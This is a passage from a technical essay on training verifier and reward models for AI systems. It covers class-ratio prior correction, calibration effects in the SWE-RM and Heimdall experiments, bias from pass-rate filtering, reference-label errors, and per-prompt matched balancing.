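3. Compute the constant from s and τ.
4. Subtract it from the log-odds of every score and convert the result back to a probability.

For a verifier that answers yes or no, the log-odds is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words, so the last step is one subtraction. A usage note from SAS, a maker of statistical software, describes an alternative in which the analyst adds the constant to the model's log-odds during fitting and omits it when scoring. It also describes weighting the examples, which can work better when the model has the wrong form.

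The second step requires information that the balanced training set doesn't contain. King and Zeng list several sources, including a census, a random sample that measures only the outcome, and a larger study from which the researcher drew the cases and controls. For a verifier, a record of every sampled attempt, including the discarded ones, can serve as the larger study if the attempts came from the target population. Otherwise the builder has to label a fresh random sample. With 400 independent attempts and τ near one half, the standard error of the constant is about 0.1. Attempts at the same prompt are not independent, so 400 attempts at 20 prompts would give a much less certain estimate.

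An error in τ affects every score. If the builder in the running example knows only that τ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the corrected probability for a medium prompt with a passed check lies between 0.67 and 0.82.

King and Zeng also warn against selecting the two groups differently on other characteristics. Their example is a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole US population. Besides having the disease, the patients differ from the healthy people in their access to doctors and their willingness to see them. Someone building a verifier makes the same mistake by taking correct attempts from one policy and incorrect attempts from another, and no single constant can correct for it.

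### Which uses survive

The ranking of attempts does not change, so best of N returns the same attempt as before. Comparisons between attempts at different prompts also stay the same, since the constant is the same for every prompt.

Changing the ratio changes the true probability that a fixed threshold corresponds to. After training at 1:4, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a true probability of 0.94. In the running example, attempts that pass the check on easy prompts still clear a threshold of 0.8, but with a threshold of 0.9 the system would abstain on everything. Too many correct examples cause the more dangerous error. After training at 4:1, a threshold of 0.8 admits any attempt with a true probability of at least one half, so the system accepts attempts that pass the check on medium prompts and even attempts that fail it on easy ones. Coverage rises from 34% to 52%, and the selective risk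 from 3.6% to 13.5%.

Elkan shows how to cause such a change on purpose. Multiplying the number of incorrect examples by t/(1 − t) makes a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores equivalent to a threshold of t on the old ones. For t = 0.8, the factor is four. In the running example, a verifier trained at 1:4 that accepts any attempt it scores above 0.5 therefore applies a threshold of exactly 0.8 on the old scores. If a verifier outputs only a verdict, the training ratio sets a threshold that perhaps nobody chose. When scores are available, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the desired threshold to the resulting probabilities.

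Changing the ratio affects compute budgets the most. Park and colleagues' rule uses the pass rate to set the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of success. If a verifier that sees only the prompt supplies that pass rate, training it at a 1:4 ratio raises the number of attempts from 2 to 4 on an easy prompt, from 7 to 21 on a medium one, and from 44 to 169 on a hard one.

The rewards keep the same order but change in size. The score gap between attempts that pass the check and attempts that fail it grows from 0.40 to 0.63 on easy prompts and shrinks from 0.23 to 0.07 on hard ones. A policy trained directly on these scores would learn relatively more from easy prompts and less from hard ones. Some training methods partly undo this by rescaling the rewards within each group of attempts at the same prompt.

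### Tests on simpler models

Simulations confirm the constant shift for logistic regression. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated medical data with outcome rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, balanced the training sets, and measured how far the log-odds of the predictions had to move to match a test set of 100,000 cases. The theory predicts shifts of −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85, and the median shifts were no higher than −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, respectively. Balancing never improved the median AUC. Refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the median error to within 0.07 of zero in nearly every scenario.

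Their real data came from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours. Malignant tumours made up 19.2% of the training set, so balancing the two groups should require a correction of −1.44. After the researchers discarded benign cases until the groups were equal, the measured correction was −1.50 (95% interval −1.72 to −1.28). The predictions also became somewhat too extreme, which adding a constant can't fix. This probably happened because fewer than 1,100 of the 2,695 training cases remained.

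Other models follow the pattern less closely. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained ensembles of decision trees on five public datasets. Discarding examples of the more common class raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, while the AUC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives per positive, the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 examples, because another sample of the same size gave 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the ratio. The change of ratio alone could produce an ECE of up to 0.486 on this dataset.

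Liu also found that prior correction undid the effect of discarding examples but not that of SMOTE, which creates artificial examples between real ones. SMOTE changes the distribution of examples within the rarer class as well as how common that class is. The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes simulations with several machine-learning methods in which recalibration did not always repair the damage from balancing the classes. None of the 71 empirical studies in its collection reports a measure of calibration.

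General-purpose recalibration can't always replace the exact formula. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) examine the common practice of fitting a logistic regression from a model's scores to the outcomes. They conclude that it may be appropriate after undersampling if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on the full dataset. This limitation arises because prior correction adds a constant to the log-odds of the score, and a logistic regression that takes the raw score as its input can't reproduce that adjustment.

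### The ratio experiment in SWE-RM

The most direct test on a modern verifier is in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, December 2025), which trained verifiers for coding agents. The verifier reads the complete record of an agent's work on a software issue and answers yes or no, and its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The base model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the labels came from software tests. The researchers held the total amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts from 2:1 to 1:8. They had too few correct attempts to go beyond 2:1.

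The verifiers were evaluated on two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, with 32 attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Without a verifier, Flash solves 51.6% of the tasks and Max solves 67.0%.

| Correct : incorrect | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
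| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

From the first row to the last, the ECE more than quadrupled on both policies, while the AUC fell by only 0.027 on Flash and 0.017 on Max. The best-of-32 success rate varied by less than 2.5 percentage points, and on Max it was highest at 1:4. These results broadly match the theory, which predicts that ranking should hardly change while calibration gets worse.

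The theory also predicts effect sizes. The table below gives the upper limit |τ − s| and an expected value for an ideal verifier, using τ = 0.516 for Flash and 0.670 for Max. The expected value is |τ − s|(1 − D), calculated with an AUC of 0.79 for Flash and 0.74 for Max and assuming that the log-odds of correct and incorrect attempts follow two normal distributions of equal spread. These figures are calculations, not results from the paper.

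| Correct : incorrect | Flash: limit | Flash: expected | Flash: measured | Max: limit | Max: expected | Max: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.151 | 0.11 | 0.080 | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.132 | 0.170 | 0.14 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.183 | 0.14 | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.28 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.316 | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.470 | 0.41 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.405 | 0.35 | 0.349 | 0.559 | 0.51 | 0.541 |

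The theory agrees closely with the measured values at 1:8 on both policies, but poorly at the other ratios. Four of the ten measured values exceed the limit, so something besides the ratio must have contributed. The theory also can't explain why 1:4 beat 1:2 on both policies, or why 2:1 beat 1:1 on Flash, which solves about half of its tasks and should have suited the balanced training set almost perfectly.

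### Why the measurements depart from the theory

Chance variation between training runs is quite possibly the right explanation. Shum and colleagues report one ECE per ratio and no repeated runs. The conference version of the paper, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026), also reports an ECE of 0.481 with 500 training examples, 0.158 with 2,000, 0.232 with 5,000, 0.137 with 25,000 and 0.067 with 100,000. More data should not make calibration worse, so the rise of 0.074 between 2,000 and 5,000 examples suggests how large the chance variation may be. No reversal in the ratio table is larger. The agreement between the two policies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one verifier per ratio probably scored both sets of attempts. If so, a single unlucky training run at 1:2 would distort both columns.

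A network may also not learn the training ratio exactly. *Prior2Posterior* (2024), a study of classifiers trained on classes of very unequal size, argues that the correction should use the *effective prior*, computed from the model's own predictions, instead of the class frequencies in the training data. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) likewise notes that a trained network's average predicted probability for a class can differ from the class's frequency.

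One can look for this in the SWE-RM results by running the calculation backwards to find the training share that would have produced each measured ECE. For the 1:2 verifier, that share is 0.22 on Flash and 0.24 on Max, well below the actual 0.33. For the 1:4 verifier, it is about 0.28 and 0.32, well above the actual 0.20. For the 1:8 verifier, it is 0.11 and 0.08, close to the actual 0.11. In these three rows, the estimates for the two policies are roughly the same, as they should be if each verifier's log-odds are off by a constant and only the size of the constant is unexpected. In the 1:1 and 2:1 rows, no single share fits both policies.

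If this reading is right, prior correction based on the nominal ratio would have left the 1:2 verifier about 0.5 too low in log-odds, so an attempt with an even chance of being correct would score 0.37. A builder can check for this by averaging the verifier's scores on held-out examples with the same ratio as the training set. An average far from s means the nominal constant is wrong.

The mix of examples may also have changed with the ratio. Shum and colleagues collected attempts from three policies and four collections of tasks, and they don't report whether each ratio had the same mix. At 2:1 they used every available correct attempt, while at 1:8 they needed only a sixth as many for the same total. The mix affected calibration in their other comparisons. ECE on Flash ranged from 0.033 to 0.138 when only the collections of tasks changed, and from 0.033 to 0.148 when only the policies changed.

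Finally, the training tasks and the test tasks differ, so the label-shift assumption fails at every ratio. The researchers also removed training tasks that no attempt had solved, but the benchmark includes tasks of every difficulty. If these differences make the verifiers score benchmark attempts too low, the extra correct examples at 2:1 would push the scores up and cancel part of the error on Flash, which would explain why 2:1 beat 1:1. The ECE can't confirm this because it discards the sign of the errors. The mean score minus the success rate would show whether the scores were too low, but the paper does not report it for each ratio.

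Small-sample bias can be ruled out as an explanation. King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare outcomes in small samples, but the bias is less than 0.001 in log-odds with 5,000 examples at a 1:8 ratio, by their approximation for a simple model.

Shum and colleagues adopted 2:1 as their default. For Max, that ratio is close to the policy's own success rate, so the choice is consistent with the theory. For Flash, the choice rests on differences that could be noise. Someone building a verifier for another policy has little reason to copy it.

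### Two verifiers with equal selection and unequal rewards

Shum and colleagues became interested in calibration because of two early verifiers. When used to choose among attempts, verifier A raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and verifier B raised it by 4.5. But when the verifiers were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed. On attempts by Max, A had an AUC of 0.764 and an ECE of 0.077, and B had an AUC of 0.669 and an ECE of 0.210.

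The ratio experiment suggests that the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts mattered less to the difference between A and B than the sources of their training data. A's data had two correct attempts for each incorrect one, and B's had one for every four incorrect ones. But A also learned from several policies and several collections of tasks, while B learned from one other model's attempts at one collection. Across all five ratios, the AUC on Max varied by only 0.021, but A and B differ by 0.095. B's calibration errors also don't look like the constant shift that a change in ratio should produce. Going from 67% correct attempts to 20% should make a verifier with B's AUC underconfident throughout, with an ECE of about 0.44. B's ECE was less than half of that, and the paper describes B as overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others.

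The paper's theoretical argument for calibration has a gap. The paper claims that using a calibrated score as the reward gives the same expected policy update as using true correctness. A verifier that gives every attempt the policy's average success rate is a counterexample. It is perfectly calibrated, but the expected update is zero because all attempts earn the same reward. For the two updates to be equal in general, the score must be each attempt's probability of correctness, which requires discrimination as well as calibration.

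A constant shift alone should do limited harm in their set-up. They sample 16 attempts per task, subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. This removes the effect of the shift entirely if the scores in a group take only two values, but some distortion remains if they take more. For example, if three attempts have true probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a verifier trained at 1:4 scores them 0.08, 0.20 and 0.43. The middle attempt, which was at the mean, is now below it, so training discourages it slightly. The order is still right, whereas a verifier with a low AUC often gets the order wrong, and training then reinforces incorrect attempts.

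*SWE-RM* also reports training a policy with what it calls a poorly calibrated reward model. That policy solved 21.0% of tasks on a multilingual benchmark, compared with 33.0% for a policy rewarded only by the final SWE-RM verifier. However, the poorly calibrated reward model was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, and the paper describes its AUC as lower too.

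*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* shows how much a reward's failure to tell correct answers from incorrect ones can, alone, hurt training. In one run, the reward checked only the format of the answer. The policy produced the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only a third as much as it did with an exact verifier, which raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%.

Using the verifiers from the ratio experiment as rewards could separate the two causes. The verifier trained at 1:4 had a worse ECE on Max than verifier B (0.299 against 0.210) but a much better AUC (0.742 against 0.669). Shum and colleagues don't report using it as a reward. If training with it succeeded, poor calibration could not be why B failed. If training failed, repeating the run after prior correction would show whether the constant caused the failure.

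## Dropping prompts that are too easy or too hard

A filter on the pass rate removes whole prompts, so a verifier trained on the rest learns less about how difficulty affects correctness. By contrast, changing the overall ratio of correct to incorrect attempts shifts the log-odds of every score by the same constant. The most common filter keeps a prompt only if the policy solves it sometimes but not always. This is standard when training policies, because methods that compare each attempt with its group's average learn nothing when all attempts in the group earn the same reward. Verifiers learn from every labelled attempt, even when all attempts at a prompt fail, so filtering their data needs a different justification.

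### The Heimdall experiment

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) describes a verifier for competition mathematics that reasons at length before it gives a verdict of 1 or 0. To build its training set, Shi and Jin sampled 16 attempts per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and labelled each attempt by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. They then removed every problem whose attempts were all correct or all incorrect. They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that did not. Its accuracy on attempts at AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. A second training run without the filter reached a lower accuracy, and the gap widened as training went on.

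Their explanation is that problems with only correct or only incorrect attempts teach the verifier to recognize a problem's difficulty instead of finding the mistake in a solution. It then overrates solutions to easy problems and underrates solutions to hard ones.

This shortcut works well in the running example. On an easy prompt, an attempt is probably correct whether it passes the check (0.964) or fails it (0.563), so the verdict "correct" earns more reward on average either way. On a hard prompt, "incorrect" earns more whatever the check shows. The check should change the verdict only on medium prompts. A verifier that judges difficulty and ignores the attempt is right 82% of the time, slightly more often than one that uses only the check (80%). A verifier that uses both is right just 88% of the time. On prompts that the policy always or never solves, difficulty alone gives the right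 verdict every time.

However, an ideal verifier trained on all the data would use both kinds of evidence, and no filter could improve its accuracy on the same mix of prompts. The gain in Heimdall must therefore come from how a real network learns in limited time, or from differences between the training problems and AIME. The experiment compares one training curve with the filter to one without. It can't show whether the removed problems misled the verifier or merely wasted training steps, because at any step the unfiltered run had seen fewer problems with both correct and incorrect attempts.

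Breaking down errors by pass rate could help settle this. A verifier that judges difficulty rather than correctness should fail mostly on incorrect attempts at easy problems and correct attempts at hard ones. Shi and Jin plot errors against pass rate for the filtered version and find that problems that are hard to solve are not necessarily hard to verify. For example, Heimdall misjudged 17 of 64 attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 67%. They don't show the same plot for the unfiltered version.

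### Do other correctness scores rely on difficulty?

Evidence from other ways of predicting correctness makes Shi and Jin's explanation plausible. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the usual AUC, computed over attempts at many prompts, into two parts:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}},$$

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both attempts answer the same prompt. A score that depends only on the prompt has a within-prompt AUC of exactly one half, because it gives all attempts at a prompt the same score. Its pooled AUC can still be high. In the running example, difficulty alone gives a pooled AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.80 for the check alone, although difficulty is useless for choosing among attempts at one prompt. If the test set has only one attempt per prompt, λ is zero and the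 pooled AUC contains no information about this ability.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested how well several scores based on a model's certainty about its own tokens rank attempts at different questions and attempts at the same question. One of them, the logit gap, ranked the correct attempt higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. About 99% of all pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUC was 0.799 and barely reflected the weaker same-question result. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that its correctness predictors perform much worse when ranking attempts at the same question.

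Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied a small network (a probe) that predicts correctness from a language model's internal activations. On difficult mathematics problems, the probe's AUC was 0.81 for both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model. When they controlled for five variables, including problem difficulty and attempt length, the AUC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

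The same study contains evidence against a simple version of Shi and Jin's account. The probe's training data included problems that were too hard for the model, and a probe that had learned to judge difficulty should have given low scores to attempts at them. Yet for the larger model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 80% of the incorrect attempts at such problems, compared with 47% of the incorrect attempts that remained recoverable to the end. The probe was well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.014 for one model and 0.024 for the other.

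*Variation in Verification* reports similar evidence from 15 language models used as verifiers. The models accepted correct answers more often on easy problems, but they did not systematically accept more wrong answers on them. A verifier that judged only difficulty would accept more of both. Verifiers trained on unfiltered data therefore risk learning difficulty instead of correctness, but not all of them do.

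### What the verifier loses

Difficulty is real evidence about correctness, even though a verifier can also use it as a shortcut. Suppose the builder in the running example keeps only medium prompts. The verifier learns that an attempt is correct with probability 0.75 if it passes the check and 0.125 if it fails. Nothing in its training data shows how these probabilities change with difficulty, so it will probably give the same scores on all prompts. It would then give 0.75 to any attempt that passes the check, although the true probability is 0.964 on an easy prompt and 0.25 on a hard one. Its log-odds would be 2.20 too low on the easy prompt and 2.20 too high on the hard one, so adding a single constant to them can't correct both.

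These scores still have an ECE of zero on the full population, but using them to make decisions across prompts leads to worse results. At an acceptance threshold of 0.7, a verifier that uses difficulty and the check accepts 46% of attempts, of which 9.2% are wrong. The verifier trained on medium prompts accepts 60%, of which 25% are wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the verifier trained on medium prompts accepts nothing.

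The system also misallocates compute if it treats every prompt as medium difficulty. It then assigns seven attempts to each prompt, but two would be enough on an easy prompt, and on a hard prompt seven attempts have only a 52% chance of producing a correct answer.

Dropping only the easy prompts or only the hard ones makes the errors lopsided. Garg and colleagues trained their verifier in two stages and dropped problems with a difficulty above 0.8 in the second, after the verifier's ratings began to cluster around the midpoint of the scale. They suspected that these problems were too hard for the verifier's token limit. But they also raised that limit, doubled the batch size and added a term to encourage varied outputs at the same time, so we can't tell from their results what the filter contributed.

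The verifier's main proposed use is to decide when to stop sampling. The system scores two attempts and samples more only if the verifier classifies both as incorrect. This decision depends heavily on difficulty, because a convincing attempt at a very hard problem is much more likely to be wrong than an equally convincing attempt at an easy one. A verifier trained on few very hard problems could therefore stop too early on the problems that need more attempts. The first stage had no difficulty filter, which may have limited the harm.

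### When the filter is worth using

The filter makes the most sense for best of N. All candidates answer the same prompt, so knowing its difficulty doesn't help choose between them, and the verifier should spend its training on learning to tell good solutions from bad ones. The same applies when the verifier rewards a policy and the training method compares only attempts at the same prompt. If the filter helps the verifier tell solutions apart as much as Heimdall's training curves suggest, losing calibrated probabilities matters little in these cases.

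A builder who uses verifier scores to decide when to abstain or how much compute to spend should keep the full range of pass rates unless a test on their own data shows that the filter helps. Dropping the easiest and hardest prompts directly removes information about difficulty, while the evidence for the benefit is a single comparison that measured accuracy and not calibration. The builder could also keep a smaller share of these prompts instead of dropping them all, since weighting can correct for prompts that are rare in the training set but not for prompts that are absent.

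The builder can also train the verifier on medium prompts and add difficulty back afterwards. In the running example, a passed check adds 1.10 to the log-odds on every prompt. If a separate model estimates that a prompt has a pass rate of 0.1, adding its log-odds of −2.20 gives −1.10, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.25. This method is exact only if the check is equally reliable at every difficulty. *Variation in Verification* found that verifiers recognize correct answers less often on hard problems, which suggests that the amount a verdict should add changes with difficulty. The builder would therefore have to fit the combination on labelled attempts from the whole range of difficulty.

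Results from policy training also give reason for caution about narrow bands. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of selecting, weighting and mixing training data for a policy. One kept only prompts whose estimated pass rate was strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. Over 12 training runs with different random seeds on Qwen2.5-7B, neither this filter nor any of the other seven selection and weighting methods clearly improved on using all the data. Training raised average accuracy by 7.76 points, while the average results of these methods differed by less than one point. A verifier might respond differently, but Heimdall's single pair of runs is weak evidence by this standard.

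### True and estimated pass rates

So far, the filter has used the true pass rate. Such a filter selects only prompts, so the selection term is zero for the prompts that remain.

Real filters use an estimated pass rate, which depends on the labels of the sampled attempts. If the builder then trains on the same attempts, the filter also selects by label. Suppose the builder samples eight attempts at each prompt and requires at least one success and one failure. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.05 has no successes in eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the filter keeps it 34% of the time. All the successes are in the kept batches, so their average share of successes is 0.05/0.34, or about 15%. At a true pass rate of 0.01, the filter keeps only 8% of batches, and these average 12.9% successes. The average cannot fall below 12.5%, because every kept batch has at least one success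 in eight.

| True pass rate | Kept with 8 attempts | Average successes if kept | Kept with 16 attempts | Average successes if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 12.9% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 14.9% | 56% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 17.6% | 81% | 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 82.4% | 81% | 87.7% |

The earlier calculation for the Qwen2.5-Math filter, which used six attempts, extends to any number of attempts k and any pass rate p. The selection term is

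$$\log\frac{1-p^{\,k-1}}{1-(1-p)^{\,k-1}}.$$

The numerator is the probability that a correct attempt is kept after filtering, and the denominator is the same probability for an incorrect attempt. The term is positive for hard prompts and negative for easy ones, so prompts look more similar in difficulty than they are. In the running example with eight attempts, if an attempt on a hard prompt passes the check, an ideal verifier trained on the kept batches gives it a 0.39 probability of being correct instead of 0.25. With 16 attempts, as in Heimdall, that probability is 0.30.

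A narrower band causes a larger distortion. Liang and colleagues sampled five attempts per prompt, so an estimated pass rate strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 means two or three successes, and every surviving group has a success rate of 40% or 60%. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1 survives only 8% of the time, but when it does, an average of 42% of its sampled attempts are successes. A verifier trained on such groups would get almost no information about difficulty from the labels, much as if the builder had taken equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts from each prompt.

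The estimate can't prove that a prompt is impossible either. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, sampled six attempts per problem from four small language models. Between 5.1% and 8.3% of GSM8K problems, and between 28.7% and 43.5% of problems in the harder MATH dataset, had no correct attempt. When a problem's pass rate is 0.1, all six attempts fail 53% of the time, so some of these problems are probably only moderately hard.

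Zhou and colleagues then tried six runs without random sampling, five of them with altered internal activations, and solved 10.3% to 22.9% of the problems that the six samples had missed. They stress that this doesn't show what the unmodified model would solve in ordinary use. But it does mean that whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the particular sample and the sampling method. In an unfiltered verifier dataset, problems counted as never solved contribute only incorrect attempts.

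### Filtering on one batch and training on another

The builder can avoid this bias by sampling one batch of attempts to estimate the pass rate and decide whether to keep the prompt, then sampling a second batch for training. The second batch doesn't affect the decision, so correct and incorrect attempts at a given prompt are equally likely to be selected. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.05 is still kept 34% of the time, but on average 5% of its training attempts are correct, instead of 14.9%.

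Some data selection for policies already works this way. *IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples eight attempts at each problem to decide which problems to use, and training then draws eight new ones. It starts from a uniform prior over possible pass rates, so a problem with s successes in eight attempts gets an average estimated pass rate of (s + 1)/10. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1, so the problem is not treated as impossible. The prior makes selection less extreme, but by itself it would not remove the bias that arises when builders use the same attempts twice.

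The same problem affects evaluations. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) compares a new method with ordinary sampling on problems grouped by difficulty, and the ordinary samples also help determine the groups. By definition, ordinary sampling solves none of the problems in the hardest group. The paper notes that avoiding this problem would require an independent set of attempts.

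A second batch requires extra sampling and will often contain only failures or only successes, which Shi and Jin wanted to avoid. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, eight new attempts contain no success 66% of the time. If the builder discards those batches as well, the bias returns. The builder can't keep the share of successes at each prompt unbiased and also guarantee that every prompt has both outcomes.

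A builder who can't generate a second batch can instead keep an attempt only if the other attempts at the same prompt include both successes and failures. If a prompt has one success and seven failures, this rule keeps every failure but drops the success, because the other seven attempts all failed. Over many batches, the rule gives correct and incorrect attempts the same chance of selection, even though it sometimes drops a prompt's only success. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* uses a similar leave-one-out calculation to estimate a prompt's difficulty without using the outcome of the attempt being predicted.

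Correcting the data after filtering is much harder, because the selection term depends on the true pass rate. If a kept batch has one success in eight, the maximum likelihood estimate of that rate, accounting for the filter, is zero. The batch does little to distinguish a pass rate of 0.01 from one of 0.05, even though the two require very different corrections.

### Why label errors gather at the extremes

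A prompt can have a very low estimated pass rate because it is hard or because its reference answer is wrong. Selecting prompts with no recorded success therefore also selects wrong references. Suppose 3% of prompts in the running example, whatever their difficulty, have a wrong reference that no attempt matches. With eight attempts per prompt, these make up 15% of the prompts with no recorded success. With 16 attempts the share rises to 29%, and with 64 it exceeds 98%, because by then the policy has solved almost every prompt with a valid reference. Real datasets also contain problems with valid references that the policy can't solve, so the share would rise less.

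Several mathematical datasets have enough errors for this to matter:

- *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers to problems in the Big-Math collection that a rule-based checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and the errors affected 42.1% of the prompts concerned. The most common cause was a difference in language between the answer and the reference.
- *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied supposedly incorrect answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. In 9.0% of cases, the reference listed only some of the valid answers.
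- Shi and Jin ran Heimdall on 8,192 synthetic problems from NuminaMath, and it confidently rejected the reference solutions of nearly half. They checked ten of the rejected solutions by hand and agreed with Heimdall on all ten.

These figures show that errors are common among rejected answers or in the references, but not how errors vary with the pass rate. The best measurement of that comes from coding. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited the tests in SWE-Gym, which serve as reference answers. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that followed the task description. Of the tasks that a policy never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Labels from human annotators in another study gave a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. When Zhang and colleagues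 added the missing requirement to the descriptions of faulty tasks, the policy solved them 2.1 more times in eight attempts on average.

Subhnil and colleagues found much smaller effects in mathematics. Their labels marked some correct answers as incorrect, for example when a model answered "true" and the reference was "yes". Correcting these labels changed the share of failures they attributed to problems beyond the model by at most 0.6 percentage points. But the correction covered only a few kinds of mismatch and could not detect wrong reference answers.

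A wrong reference answer can reverse the labels in a verifier's training data. Suppose the policy correctly solves a prompt 90% of the time, but the reference is wrong. Those correct attempts are all labelled incorrect, so an easy prompt looks almost impossible. If 2% of attempts make the same mistake as the reference, a set of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one recorded success. The prompt then passes the filter with a wrong solution labelled correct, while most of the solutions labelled incorrect are right. A verifier trained on such data learns to give sound reasoning low scores.

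Checker errors cause a related problem at the other extreme. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers at random, a prompt that the policy always solves has a 57% chance of at least one recorded failure in eight attempts. The filter then keeps the prompt only because of a label error, and every attempt labelled incorrect is actually correct.

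Removing prompts with no recorded success reduces label errors, and it helps a verifier more than a policy. In the training runs of Zhang and colleagues, faulty tasks that the policy had never solved made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts but only 0.9% of the groups from which the policy could learn, because attempts at the same faulty task nearly always earned the same reward. A verifier would have learned from all of those false labels. But the filter would have removed only 40% of the faulty tasks in their training set, and it doesn't remove wrong patches that pass the tests, which made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty.

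Checking the reference answers is more precise than dropping every unsolved prompt. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, had a stronger model answer each question in its dataset. The stronger model reproduced the reference answer for about 80% of questions on the first attempt and for another 8% within four more attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) applied this kind of check to hard problems. It selected problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 16 attempts, and kept only those for which at least one of two stronger models reproduced the reference answer within two attempts. A verifier builder can use the same rule to keep hard prompts with trustworthy labels, although it also discards valid problems that the stronger models can't solve.

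## Balancing within each prompt and training on pairs

A builder who keeps prompts of every difficulty can still prevent difficulty from predicting correctness in the training data by taking equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts at each prompt. Hu and Chong's supervised data, with one success and one failure per software issue, is balanced this way, as is any set of correct–incorrect pairs used to train a reward model. Epidemiologists call this a *matched* case-control design. For each patient, they recruit one or more healthy people of, say, the same age and sex, so that age and sex can't explain a difference in exposure. For a verifier, the prompt is the matching variable. Sjölander, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies*, note that matching fixes the ratio of cases to controls at every level of the matching variable, which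 breaks the link between that variable and the outcome.

### What balancing does to the scores

At a prompt with pass rate p, the policy produces p/(1−p) correct attempts for every incorrect one. To get equal numbers, the builder has to select incorrect attempts p/(1−p) times as often as correct ones, which makes the selection term minus the log-odds of the pass rate. The true log-odds of an attempt is the log-odds of the pass rate plus the evidence in the attempt itself, so the pass rate cancels:

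$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{balanced}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{incorrect})}}_{\text{population}} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Only the middle term remains. In the running example it is 1.10 for a passed check and −1.95 for a failed one, so an ideal verifier trained on the balanced data gives a probability of 0.75 after a passed check at every prompt. The true probabilities are 0.964, 0.75 and 0.25.

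These errors are invisible in the average. The table counts the attempts that pass the check among 1,000 fresh attempts.

| Prompts | Attempts that pass | Actually correct | Correct according to a score of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 336 | 324 | 252 |
| Medium | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Hard | 144 | 36 | 108 |
| All | 600 | 450 | 450 |

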